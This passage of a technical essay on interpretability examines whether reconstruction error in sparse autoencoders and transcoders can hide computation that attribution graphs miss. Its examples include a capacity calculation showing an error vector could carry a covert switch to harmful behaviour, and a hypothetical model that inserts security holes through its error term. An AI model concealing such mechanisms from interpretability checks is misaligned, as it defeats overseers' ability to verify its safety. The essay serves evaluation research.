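Qwen's dictionary has the lowest total error in the table but the highest error on the rest. Converted to length, that error is more than half as long as the signal the dictionary is meant to reconstruct there. The corrected figure also puts Qwen and Gemma-2-9B in the same order as their added losses. It doesn't predict added loss in general, though. Pythia-70M has the lowest corrected error in the table and one of the highest added losses, 0.176 nats.

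These dictionaries were fairly small and trained on encyclopedia text, with 64 active features per token. The size of the problem varies widely among dictionaries that other groups have released. Delisle and Tan found that the error on the rest was typically only 1.02 to 1.05 times the total in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, but the ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope. Much of the variation comes from how researchers prepare the activations. Qwen Scope's developers drop extremely long activations during training. When Delisle and Tan applied an approximate version of that filter, which removed about 0.8% of activations, the ratio fell to about 1.03. The GPT-2 dictionary has a ratio of 1.03 on activations rescaled to a common size and 10.9 on the original ones.

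Applying the correction to the 11.5% and 21.7% requires knowing $w$ for those models. Delisle and Tan studied the residual stream, whereas a transcoder reconstructs MLP outputs, where the share may be quite different. It could be high in the early layers that write the massive activations. If $w$ were 0.5, the 21.7% would become 43%. Measuring $w$ requires only a sample of activations, so a developer could easily publish it alongside the error.

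Features can also reconstruct the dominant direction accurately without explaining anything. Many different sets of features can add up to the same direction, and Delisle and Tan found that each training run produces a different set. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal most damaged predictions had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. An evaluator who started with the most important features would mostly be examining features specific to one training run.

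To fix this, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. In Qwen, this lowered the error on the rest from 33.0% to 21.8% and reduced added loss by 44%. In the other eight models in the table, the error fell by less than 5% of its previous value. Across all nine, 11% to 28% of the remaining variance was still unexplained.

### What the error contains

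Some of the error may remain because the dictionary is too small to have features for all of the model's concepts. Ameisen and colleagues attribute their errors partly to this. If this were the only cause, large enough dictionaries would remove the error, but in earlier work at OpenAI, the error seemed to level off above zero as autoencoders grew.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well linear regressions could predict an autoencoder's error vector from the activation. They ran released autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 passages of text, fitted the regressions on 150,000 activations, and tested them on another 97,000.

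The errors were surprisingly predictable. Depending on the autoencoder, the regressions explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the error's squared length from token to token, and between 15% and 72% of the error vector itself. (The paper's summary gives these figures as over 90% and about half.) A small dictionary's error on a token, multiplied by a constant, also predicted a larger dictionary's error on that token well. Larger dictionaries had lower error overall, but mostly reconstructed poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones.

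Missing features should mostly fall in the part of the error that is linearly predictable from the activation. If the model represents a concept as a direction and the dictionary has no feature for it, the concept's strength on a given token is, at least approximately, how far the activation extends in that direction. What the dictionary misses is then roughly a linear function of the activation.

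Engels and colleagues therefore suspected that the unpredictable part, which they call nonlinear error, contains fewer missing features. Several results support this. In the middle layers they examined most closely, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error alone reconstructed its target less well than one trained on the predictable part, and its features were harder to interpret. They also tested whether the error came from poor activation values for the existing features, but a slower search for better values reduced the nonlinear error only slightly.

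These results are mostly discouraging for an absence claim. The predictable part of the error could be harmful, because a missing feature for planting security holes would be just as predictable as a missing feature for French poetry. The regressions would also be unlikely to reveal a rare feature. A feature active on one token in 100,000 might not occur in a test set of 97,000, and would have a tiny effect on the percentages if it did. Growing the dictionary doesn't seem to remove the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues found that both parts increased the model's loss in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part does affect the model's predictions. It might consist of computation that sparse linear features cannot represent, but the experiments do not show whether any of that computation matters for safety.

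The dominant-direction problem probably does not account for these findings. Engels and colleagues skipped the first 200 tokens of each passage and used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Delisle and Tan later found that the correction makes little difference for those two suites. Their experiments also left a substantial error after they dealt with the dominant direction. This is consistent with some error being hard to remove, but they did not test what the remaining error represents. Both papers study autoencoders. A transcoder must also approximate the MLP's nonlinear function, so its errors may have additional causes, and missing features may account for a different share of them.

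### Lower error does not always mean a better graph

Reconstruction error weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, while graph scores weight it by how much later features and outputs depend on it. Suppose an activation has a variance of 99 along one direction, which no later feature uses, and a variance of 1 along another, which supplies all the input to an important feature. A dictionary that reconstructs only the first direction has an error of 1%, but all of that feature's input comes from an error node. A dictionary that reconstructs the second direction perfectly but misses a tenth of the variance along the first has an error of 9.9%, yet it fully explains the feature's input.

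Der and colleagues found a milder reversal of this kind in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared an ordinary per-token autoencoder with a nested one, in which half of the features must also reconstruct the average activation over each conversation turn on their own. This requirement slightly raised the normalised squared error on single tokens, from 0.162 to 0.167. But on graphs of 300 conversations with two, four or six turns, the nested autoencoder had higher completeness and replacement scores at every length.

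The comparison has some weaknesses. The difference in error is small, and it comes from autoencoders trained on layer 19, whereas the graphs used separately trained ones at layers 6, 11, 16 and 21. The graphs also have one set of nodes per turn, which may favour an autoencoder trained partly on turn averages. The autoencoder trained only on turn averages shows a larger reversal, with the lowest error (0.097) and the lowest graph scores. But its error was measured on turn averages, so it is not directly comparable with the errors of the other two.

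The same study also shows that an error percentage is hard to interpret without its measurement conditions. Its per-token error of 16.2% is more than 400 times the 0.037% that Delisle and Tan report for the base version of the same model, even though Der and colleagues used a larger dictionary with twice as many active features. The two groups measured different layers on different kinds of text and used different denominators. Much of the gap probably arises because Der and colleagues measured only the assistant's turns, which exclude the start of the conversation, where massive activations often occur.

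## How a small contribution can decide an output

The scores and the reconstruction error measure how much of a computation the features miss. Contrary to the second premise of the inference, missing a small amount can have a large effect on behaviour, because language models subtract, apply thresholds and multiply signals together, and each of these operations can give a small contribution a large effect. The premise would hold if a model only added up positive contributions, since an input that supplies 1% of such a sum can change it by only 1%.

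### Cancellation and thresholds

Error influence is calculated from the absolute value of each input, so an error node can look unimportant when large inputs nearly cancel. In a hypothetical example, a feature receives +50 from some features, −49 from others and +1 from an error node. It becomes active when its total input exceeds 1.5. The absolute values sum to 100, so the error node's share is 1%. The total input is 50 − 49 + 1 = 2, which is above the threshold. Without the error node, it would be 1 and the feature would be inactive.

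The edge weight also understates the effect. Removing the error node, which has an edge of +1 to the feature, lowers the feature's input from 2 to 1. This is below the feature's JumpReLU threshold, so its activation falls from 2 to 0, not to 1, and it stops contributing to later features and to the output.

An evaluator can look for such cases, because the graph keeps the sign of each edge. Let $z_t$ be a feature's total input, $\theta_t$ its threshold and $e_t$ the signed sum of its edges from error nodes. An active feature needs the error nodes to stay active if

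$$z_t - e_t \le \theta_t$$

In the example, 2 − 1 = 1, which is below 1.5. This is only a first check, because an error node early in the model can also affect a feature through the features in between.

Choosing the next token can also work like a threshold. Suppose token A has a logit of 20.0, token B has a logit of 19.9, and an error node supplies 0.2 of A's logit, or 1%. Without that contribution, A's logit falls to 19.8, and a program that always picks the most probable token would pick B. The rest of the text would then continue from B. If the program samples instead, the effect is mild. Considering only these two tokens, A's probability drops from 52.5% to 47.5%. A contribution this small decides the outcome only when two candidates are nearly tied.

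### Direction

The effect of an error vector depends on its direction as well as its length. A feature projects an activation onto a particular direction, so only the component along that direction affects it. If an activation has a length of 100 and the squared error is 5% of its squared length, the error vector has a length of 100 × √0.05 ≈ 22.4. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a randomly oriented vector of this length typically extends only 22.4/√4096 ≈ 0.35 along any given direction. A vector of the same length that points along that direction extends the full 22.4, or 64 times as far.

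With a threshold of 1.5, an aligned error with a length barely above 1.5 could activate a feature, and its squared error would be only about 0.02%. A randomly oriented error would typically need to be 64 times as long to contribute as much. Its length would be 96, nearly that of the activation itself. But this factor of 64 applies only to a single direction. A model uses thousands of directions at once, and a random error contributes a little to each, so its total effect on the model need not be 64 times smaller.

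Transcoder errors could easily be aligned in this way. When a transcoder is missing a feature, that feature's contribution is left in the error, and it points in a direction that later layers may have learned to read.

Some evidence suggests that errors contain information relevant to safety. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes (simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations) to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They tested the probes on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Linear probes on the residual stream were nearly perfect, while linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction did significantly worse. Some of the information about harmful intent therefore seems to have been in the error. This doesn't show that the model used it,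 because a probe can pick up information that later layers ignore.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in a translation task with transcoders for a small Gemma model, removing essentially all of the most active features left the output unchanged on some prompts. The paper attributes this at least partly to relevant information in the error term, although less active features may also have contributed.

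### Capacity

A small error vector also has room for far more information than a harmful mechanism might need. Information theory sets a limit on how much a noisy signal can convey. For a signal in $n$ dimensions with independent Gaussian noise, the limit in bits is

$$C = \frac{n}{2}\log_2(1 + \text{SNR})$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the signal's power divided by the noise's power in each dimension. Suppose the ratio is 0.1, so that the noise is ten times as strong as the signal. With 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 2,048 × log₂(1.1), or about 280 bits. A switch between ordinary and harmful behaviour needs only one.

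The model could send that one bit without an elaborate code, by putting the whole signal into one direction. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, the signal's total power is 0.1 × 4,096, or about 410, and its length is the square root of that, about 20. The signal would therefore be about 20 standard deviations above the noise in that direction. Even with a ratio of 0.006, it would be about five above.

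This calculation shows only what could fit in an error vector. The noise in a real model may not be independent or Gaussian, and the model would have to learn both to write the signal and to read it later. The formula is not evidence that training produces such a mechanism, but the calculation does refute the argument that an error vector is too small to contain one.

### Gating and amplification

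Some parts of a transformer multiply signals together, which lets a small signal control a large one. In many recent models, including the Llama family, each MLP neuron computes two numbers from its input and multiplies them, with one acting as a gate on the other. Suppose the other number is 40 and an error vector raises the gate from 0 to 0.5. The neuron then outputs 20 instead of 0.

Attention can act as a gate too. An attention layer gives each earlier position a score and converts the scores into weights with an exponential function. If there are only two positions and their scores are equal, each gets half the weight, but raising one score by 3 gives that position about 95%. An error that shifts the scores could therefore change which information the layer brings in. The attribution graph would not show this, because it keeps the attention pattern fixed.

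Effects can also grow from layer to layer. If each layer enlarged a disturbance by 30%, it would be nearly 14 times as large after ten layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that per-layer transcoders trained on the original model's activations added as little as 0.18 to the loss when each received those activations. When each instead received an input containing the errors of earlier transcoders, the added loss rose to between 2.9 and 3.5.

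Errors clearly accumulate in a replacement model, but this is weaker evidence that the original model's layers amplify them, because the transcoders may do badly on inputs unlike their training data. Transcoders trained on inputs that already contained errors had an added loss as low as 0.32 in the same test, but 1.6 to 2.2 when they received clean inputs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concludes that these transcoders had partly learned to compensate for earlier errors instead of imitating the original MLPs.

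### Comparing real errors with random ones

These mechanisms show what a small error could do. Researchers have studied the effects of real errors by comparing them with random errors of the same length. Wes Gurnee published the first well-known comparison in 2024. Its result puzzled interpretability researchers, according to *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024).

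Gurnee used sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. For each activation, he picked a random point as far from the activation as the autoencoder's reconstruction was. He then ran the rest of the model from the reconstruction and from the random point, and used KL divergence to measure how much each changed the model's predictions. He did this one layer at a time, over about 2 million tokens. On average, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer, so the effect of an error depended on more than its length.

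Gurnee called the errors pathological because they seemed to do more damage than their size would suggest. Across tokens, many reconstructions did about as much damage as a random point, while many others did far more. For autoencoders trained on attention outputs, reconstructions did only 0.9 to 1.7 times as much damage as a random point on average.

The replies questioned the choice of random points. Real activations vary much more along some directions than along others, and a vector drawn uniformly from all directions usually has only a small component along the ones that matter to the model. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) found that GPT-2 small was much less sensitive to such vectors than to random ones with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Gurnee's random points therefore affected the model's output unusually little.

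Later that year, Lee and Heimersheim found that Heimersheim and Mendel's comparison was also flawed. Heimersheim and Mendel had moved each activation toward another one, which also removes part of the original activation. This removal has a large effect by itself, so it made the changes look more damaging. Lee and Heimersheim instead generated two random activations with realistic statistics and moved the original in the direction of the difference between them. They also tried the difference between two real activations from other text.

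With these fairer baselines, most of the gap disappeared. At layer 6, the reconstructions and the random changes had nearly the same average effect. The match varied considerably at other layers, so the result is less clear-cut than Engels and colleagues suggest when they write that the effect disappears.

Real errors therefore need not be unusually harmful on average. But the replies also confirm that an error's effect depends on more than its length. The correction replaces one set of random vectors with another of the same length, and the second set changes the predictions much more.

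End-to-end autoencoders also show that the size of an error doesn't determine its effect. Researchers train them to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations, and their error vectors are long but change the predictions very little. When Lee and Heimersheim stretched these vectors, the effect stayed low until a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. For comparison, two activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a milder mismatch between error size and effect. One standard type of autoencoder had a lower normalised squared error than another, 0.13 against 0.17, but a higher KL divergence, 109 against 83 in the paper's units.

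Like the error percentages, these averages are limited evidence that harmful computation is absent, since an error that decided the output on ten tokens out of 2 million would barely change them.

### Noise tolerance

Most small errors still have little effect, as the theory of superposition predicts. Because features share dimensions, each active feature interferes slightly with others. Shi and colleagues explain that a nonlinear decoder can suppress this interference when it is rare and small. A threshold is one way to do this. In the direction example, a random error typically contributes 0.35 to a feature with a threshold of 1.5. If the feature has no other input, a random error would activate it only about once in 100,000 cases.

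Heimersheim and Mendel rotated GPT-2 small's activations in random directions while keeping their length constant, and the model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from an artificial activation, the predictions began to change immediately. They call the flat region around a real activation an activation plateau.

The average error of Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder corresponds to an angle of up to 28 degrees, as calculated earlier, which is well within GPT-2's plateau for random directions. This angle is for MLP outputs, which are only part of the residual stream, so the error at one layer would usually rotate the residual stream by less. However, errors at several layers can add up, and Haiku's plateaus may have a different width.

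The model is more sensitive than usual at the edges of plateaus. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) studied plateaus in GPT-2 Large by taking pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token and gradually changing the activation for one into the activation for the other. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output for much of the way, then switched abruptly to the second's. Each additional layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the switch. Freezing the MLP outputs made the plateaus disappear, while freezing attention had little effect. The same layers therefore shrink an error in the middle of a plateau and magnify one at the edge.

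Larger models may have sharper boundaries between stable regions in activation space. In preliminary experiments on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (*Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper*, 2024) found that these boundaries seemed to sharpen as training compute increased.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether models are less tolerant of changes in directions that represent concepts. They used six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and constructed 33 directions for concepts, natural languages and programming languages. For gender, for example, they averaged the difference in activations between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated activations in an early layer toward one direction, or toward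 a mixture of two, and measured how far they could go before activations near the end of the model changed substantially.

They modelled the response to a displacement $v$ as a function of

$$\sum_i w_i\,|f_i \cdot v|^p$$

where $f_i$ is a concept direction and $w_i$ its sensitivity. If $p$ is 2, a displacement has the same effect whether it follows one direction or is an even mixture of two equally sensitive ones. If $p$ is larger, it has more effect when it follows one. The median $p$ was 2.30 for the concept directions and about 2.02 for random ones. For frequently active autoencoder features, which the researchers tested only in Gemma-2-9B, it was 2.19.

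The models therefore respond more strongly to a displacement along one concept direction than to a mixture, but only slightly. At $p$ = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs to be only about 5% longer than a displacement along one of them to have the same effect. If the formula held for 4,096 such directions at once, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not test, an error spread evenly across them would need to be 1.7 times as long as an error along one. The true exponent may be higher, since the 33 directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, it was between 3 and 3.4, which would raise the factor to between 4 and 5.5. Even 5.5 is much less than the factor of 64 in the direction example, which counted the effect on only one feature.

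Individual directions differed much more in sensitivity. The model's response, measured by KL divergence, was up to about 70 times larger for the most sensitive directions than for the least sensitive. Moderate rotations in the right direction could also change what a model wrote. Given the prompt "The other day I met someone who", Gemma-2-9B wrote about a woman's earrings after a 20-degree rotation toward the female direction, and about a man with no money for food after a 30-degree rotation toward poverty. Random rotations of this size had barely affected GPT-2, although the models differ too much for a precise comparison.

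In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found a similar combination of tolerance and sensitivity in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When they inserted artificial activations, later layers gradually came to treat these like natural ones, which suggests that the models correct disturbances. They describe the space of activations as a set of basins that draw in nearby activations. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusal and compliance occupy separate basins, and pushing an activation into the refusal basin at a single token position was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

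The researchers in that experiment chose the direction of the push for its effect on refusal, so the result does not show how often a transcoder's errors would cross such a boundary. It does show why noise tolerance offers limited reassurance. Later layers tend to correct an error that leaves the activation in its original basin, but the same tendency can make the change permanent if the error moves the activation into another basin.

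Reconstructions usually seem to stay close to natural activations. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani and colleagues (2024) moved activations step by step toward a target and recorded the step at which the output changed fastest. On average, this was step 41.1 for real activations, 41.5 for autoencoder reconstructions of real activations, and 52.5 for random targets.

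The size of an error can also help predict its effect. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) used simpler functions to approximate the changes that layers make, and compared the error on each token with the resulting change in the model's predictions. Tokens with larger errors tended to have larger changes in predictions, with rank correlations often above 0.7 in larger models but weaker in many intermediate layers. These approximations are not transcoders, but if the pattern also holds for transcoders, an evaluator could use error size to choose which tokens to examine first.

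Even with a correlation of 0.7, small errors can have large effects. To rule them out in general, an evaluator would need a limit for the model's most sensitive direction, which an average cannot provide. For a single prompt, it is more practical to remove the error terms and see whether the output changes.

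## Removing or swapping the error term to measure its effect

A researcher can measure the error term's effect by changing it, running the rest of the original model and comparing the outputs with and without the change. This experiment, called an intervention, directly tests the second premise of the inference. Reconstruction error and the graph scores do not show what the model would have done without the error.

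### What to remove and what to put in its place

The researcher first chooses a metric, a single number calculated from the model's output. For a question about grammar, this might be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", and for a question about safety, the logit of a harmful token minus that of a harmless alternative.

The next choice is what replaces the error vector. Zero ablation removes it, so the layer outputs only what the features reconstruct. If the metric stays the same, the features were enough to produce that result. Mean ablation substitutes the average error over a set of similar prompts, which keeps what the prompts have in common and removes what is specific to this one. Patching substitutes the error from a contrasting prompt to test whether the model uses information in the error that distinguishes the two prompts.

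These procedures can give different results. Suppose a model inserts a security hole only in code for one company, and the mechanism lies entirely in the error. Patching in the error from a prompt about another company would remove the hole. But if the model inserts the hole in all code, both errors contain the mechanism and patching changes nothing. Mean ablation over coding prompts would also leave the hole in place for the same reason, while zero ablation would remove it.

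A researcher can change one error node or many together. If the nodes are in several layers, removing an early error alters the input to later layers and therefore changes their errors too. The researcher must then decide whether to subtract the later errors as originally recorded or to leave out whatever the later transcoders now miss. Running the replacement model without any error terms leaves out whatever the transcoders miss at every layer and token position. The 50% match that Ameisen and colleagues report for their 18-layer model therefore means that removing every error changed the most likely next token in half of their test cases.

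### Indirect effects and gradient estimates

Researchers had put error terms into causal graphs of language models before Anthropic published its method. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, treat each feature and each error of a sparse autoencoder as a node, and measure its importance by its indirect effect on a metric $m$:

$$\text{IE}(m; a) = m\left(x_{clean} \mid do(a = a_{patch})\right) - m(x_{clean})$$

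Here $x_{clean}$ is the prompt under study, $a$ is the node and $a_{patch}$ is its value on the contrasting prompt. The notation $do(a = a_{patch})$ means the researcher sets the node to that value and lets everything after it run as usual. Without a contrasting prompt, the researcher can set the node to zero.

In one of their examples, the clean prompt is "The teacher", the contrasting prompt is "The teachers", and $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Suppose $m$ is −4 on the first prompt and 4 on the second. If swapping a single error node raises $m$ on the first prompt from −4 to −3, the node's indirect effect is 1, an eighth of the difference between the prompts.

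Calculating this exactly takes a separate run for every node. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all nodes from two forward passes and one backward pass, using the gradient of the metric:

$$\text{IE}(m; a) \approx \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{clean}} \cdot (a_{patch} - a_{clean})$$

The edges out of an error node in an attribution graph have a similar form. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, for example, computes the direct effect of an error node as the gradient at its output location multiplied by the error vector. The main difference is that an attribution graph holds attention patterns and normalisation fixed, while attribution patching follows the gradient through them.

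A gradient describes only the slope at the starting point. For example, a neuron might output the amount by which its input exceeds 1.5, or zero if the input is lower. If its input is 2, with 1 of that coming from an error node, the slope is 1, so attribution patching predicts that removing the error will lower the output by 1. The output actually falls by only 0.5, from 0.5 to zero.

Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the slope at $N$ points between the two values:

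$$\text{IE}(m; a) \approx \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{clean} + (1-\alpha)a_{patch}}\right) \cdot (a_{patch} - a_{clean})$$

Marks and colleagues use ten points, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 0.9. In the neuron example, this predicts a fall of 0.4, close to the true 0.5. In their experiments, attribution patching was accurate for most features and errors, but it underestimated the effects of nodes in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients were significantly more accurate.

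### The faithfulness ratio

To measure the effect of removing many nodes together, Marks and colleagues choose a set of nodes $C$ to keep, mean-ablate all the others and calculate

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the metric for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the metric with every node mean-ablated. A value of 1 means that the nodes in $C$ do as well as the full model, and a value of 0 means that they do no better than the averages alone. If the metric is 5 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.2 for the chosen nodes, faithfulness is 2.7/4.5, or 0.6. To test the error nodes, a researcher can let $C$ contain everything else.

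Unlike shares of influence, losses of faithfulness don't have to add up to 1. If an output requires one signal from the features and another from the errors, removing either signal destroys the output, even if the errors account for only 5% of the influence.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues applied these measures to subject-verb agreement, in which a model must choose a singular or plural verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". They trained their own autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and used the released Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. Both sets cover attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream.

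In circuits that included error nodes, about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia's performance on the task and about 500 explained most of Gemma's. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted both models and lowered the best performance that a circuit of any size could reach. Removing the error nodes of MLP and attention outputs did less damage.

The errors were not especially large. In the paper's 2024 version, which covers only Pythia, Marks and colleagues report that the errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance. The features were also necessary, since removing a few of those in the circuit eliminated the model's performance on the task even when all the errors stayed in place.

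The difference makes sense because the residual stream carries the output of every earlier layer, so an error there can affect all of it, while an MLP error affects only what one layer adds.

The error nodes of an attribution graph are MLP errors, so removing a few of them would probably do less damage than residual-stream errors do. But transcoders have a harder task than these autoencoders, and the 50% match shows that removing all of a transcoder's errors can do considerable damage.

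### Removing error nodes in Gemma-2-2B

The most detailed study of removing error nodes is *What is the functional role of SAE errors* (Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a team at AI Safety Camp. The team examined Gemma-2-2B on prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", after which the model should choose a verb that agrees with "girls". They concentrated on residual-stream errors at the last token, where the most important error nodes for this task occur. They describe their results as preliminary and partial.

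Kutsyk and colleagues first found a problem with the faithfulness ratio. On many prompts the full model hardly preferred the correct verb, so its metric was close to that of the fully ablated model, and the ratio's denominator, which is the difference between the two, was close to zero. For example, if the metric is 0.6 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 1.5 for the circuit, faithfulness is 10. They therefore kept only the prompts on which the full model's metric was above 4, which left 16,433 of 50,538.

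The filter lowered the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.833 to 0.526. Few individual prompts scored near even this corrected average, because the circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest. The filter also has a drawback for safety work because it discards prompts on which two outputs are nearly tied, where a small error can most easily decide the outcome.

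On the remaining prompts, the team mean-ablated error nodes in runs of adjacent layers. The model has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25.

| Error nodes removed | Features restored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of four layers, before about layer 10 | None | 0.8 to 1 |
| Layers 11 to 18 | None | About 0.3 |
| Layers 0 to 23 | None | 0.13 |
| Layers 0 to 23 | 25 in layer 18 | About 0.6 |
| Layers 0 to 23 | About 25 in layers 18 and 19 | About 0.75 to 0.9 |

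Removing the error nodes from a short run of early layers had little effect, so an evaluator who ran only that test would have concluded that those nodes hardly mattered. Among four-layer runs, removing the error nodes from layers 14 to 17 hurt performance most, and removing them from any run that started at layer 18 or later had very little effect. When the team started at layer 0 and removed the error nodes from progressively more layers, performance mostly declined gradually, with a sharper drop at layer 18, and reached zero only when the range extended into the late layers.

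The lower rows of the table come from restoration experiments, in which the team removed the errors and then set selected features back to their values in the unaltered run. They first guessed that the errors mattered because the model used them to compute a single feature for plural subjects in layer 18. Restoring that feature alone did nothing. Restoring a larger group recovered most of the performance, and restoring as few as three top features over a range extending to layer 21 recovered all of it.

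A large part of the errors' effect therefore passed through features that a person could inspect. This is somewhat encouraging for a claim that harmful computation is absent, since such a computation in an early error node might also leave visible traces in later features. But no group of restored features could make up for removing the error node in the last layer, which suggests that some of its effect reached the output without passing through any feature.

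### Rival explanations

Restoring features shows which route an effect takes, but not what the errors contain. Kutsyk and colleagues favour cross-layer superposition, the idea that a model computes one feature gradually over several layers. An autoencoder trained on a single layer might miss the partial results because they don't yet correspond to a recognisable concept. This would explain why the early error nodes were connected mostly to one another, and why their importance fell sharply after layer 18, once the main features had appeared.

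The errors might also contain ordinary features that the autoencoders failed to learn. The team consider this less likely because about 12 successive autoencoders would all have had to miss features for a very common grammatical task. They also considered whether the errors hold redundant features left over from earlier in training, but removing the errors seemed to do more damage than removing redundant features would.

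When the team swapped in errors from a contrasting prompt, the model shifted toward the other form of the verb. This suggests that the errors contain information specific to the task, since errors without it should not push the output in a particular direction. Removing the errors may also give later layers an input they cannot handle, which could still explain part of the ablation results.

The team also trained probes to test whether errors hold logical combinations of simpler properties, such as whether exactly one of two statements is true. The probes initially seemed to work better on the errors than on the residual stream, even for simple properties. The advantage disappeared with a better training method, so the experiments were inconclusive. A direct test of cross-layer superposition would need a crosscoder, a network that learns one set of features shared by many layers, but the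 team could not train one successfully.

Under all the explanations, the model's performance on this task depended heavily on residual-stream errors. None of them implies that the errors contained anything harmful, since choosing the right verb is ordinary behaviour. If removing the errors causes a large change, an evaluator learns that the features are not enough to explain the behaviour, but still has to find out what is missing.

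### How well attribution predicts ablation

Ablating every node separately is slow, so it would help to predict the results from attribution. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in their graphs with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second in the original model. The Spearman correlation, which compares rank order, was 0.72. A feature's influence on the output also predicted the effect of ablating it on the output significantly better than its direct edges or the size of its activation did.

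The rank correlation of 0.72 supports using influence to decide which nodes to examine first, but it allows many exceptions and doesn't show that influence predicts the size of an effect. The experiment tested features, not error nodes. Researchers could run the same test on error nodes, since subtracting a recorded error vector from an MLP's output is as easy as subtracting a feature's contribution.

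Kutsyk and colleagues ran such a test for residual-stream errors. At the two token positions with most of the important error nodes, attribution patching correlated almost perfectly with the effects of patching each node individually. Attribution predicted the effects of joint removal less well. Removing the errors across eight consecutive layers did much more damage than removing the ten most important features in each layer, even where the features had the larger total attribution. They caution that ablation effects are noisy and that features may not be a fair comparison, since a single error node can combine many mechanisms.

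*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, by Guo, Li and Chen (2026), tested how well gradients predict the effect of ablating single features in four pairs of models and autoencoders from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect. Predictions based on how a feature's activation varied with the output across prompts were right about the direction in only 17% to 35% of cases.

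Guo and colleagues also give an example in which the size of a change to the activations is a misleading guide to its effect. Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Ablating one feature barely altered this probability. Ablating another changed the activations only a quarter as much but raised the probability to 40.3%. The gradient predicted both results. The researchers chose this example after seeing their main results, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. They left the autoencoder's error in place throughout.

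Their paper contains a mathematical argument that applies to errors as well. An evaluator might try to avoid interventions by checking whether large errors tend to accompany bad outputs. Suppose the observed activations never vary along some direction $\zeta$. Let $F(x)$ be the model's true response to an activation $x$, let $x_1$ be one of the observed activations, and define a second function

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$$

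The added term is zero on every observed activation, so analyzing those observations cannot distinguish $F_\zeta$ from $F$. But if an intervention moves the activation by $\Delta$, the two responses differ by $\zeta \cdot \Delta$, which could be large. Removing an error can move an activation in such an unobserved direction, and a researcher then has to use the model's gradients or run the experiment to learn the effect.

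### When the error changes with the features

An attribution graph treats each error as a constant, but in the original model, intervening on a feature also changes the errors in later layers. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Most of its experiments use TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features at each token position and set the rest to zero. A tiny change can therefore raise a feature just below the cutoff from zero to a substantial value.

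In five public pairs of autoencoders at adjacent layers, removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in feature activations, on average. An ordinary attribution graph misses these switches because it keeps the original set of active features. Li proposes a margin graph, which predicts every feature's new score, then reapplies the activation cutoff. For one pair in Pythia-70M, this lowered the median error in predicted feature activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change would give an error of 1.

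More accurate feature activations gave worse predictions of the output. On a subject-verb agreement task, Li inserted the predicted activations into the model, kept the old reconstruction error and measured the change in the difference between two verb logits. The table gives the average error over 4,893 interventions.

| Prediction | Error, in logits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attribution graph | 0.146 |
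| No change | 0.237 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

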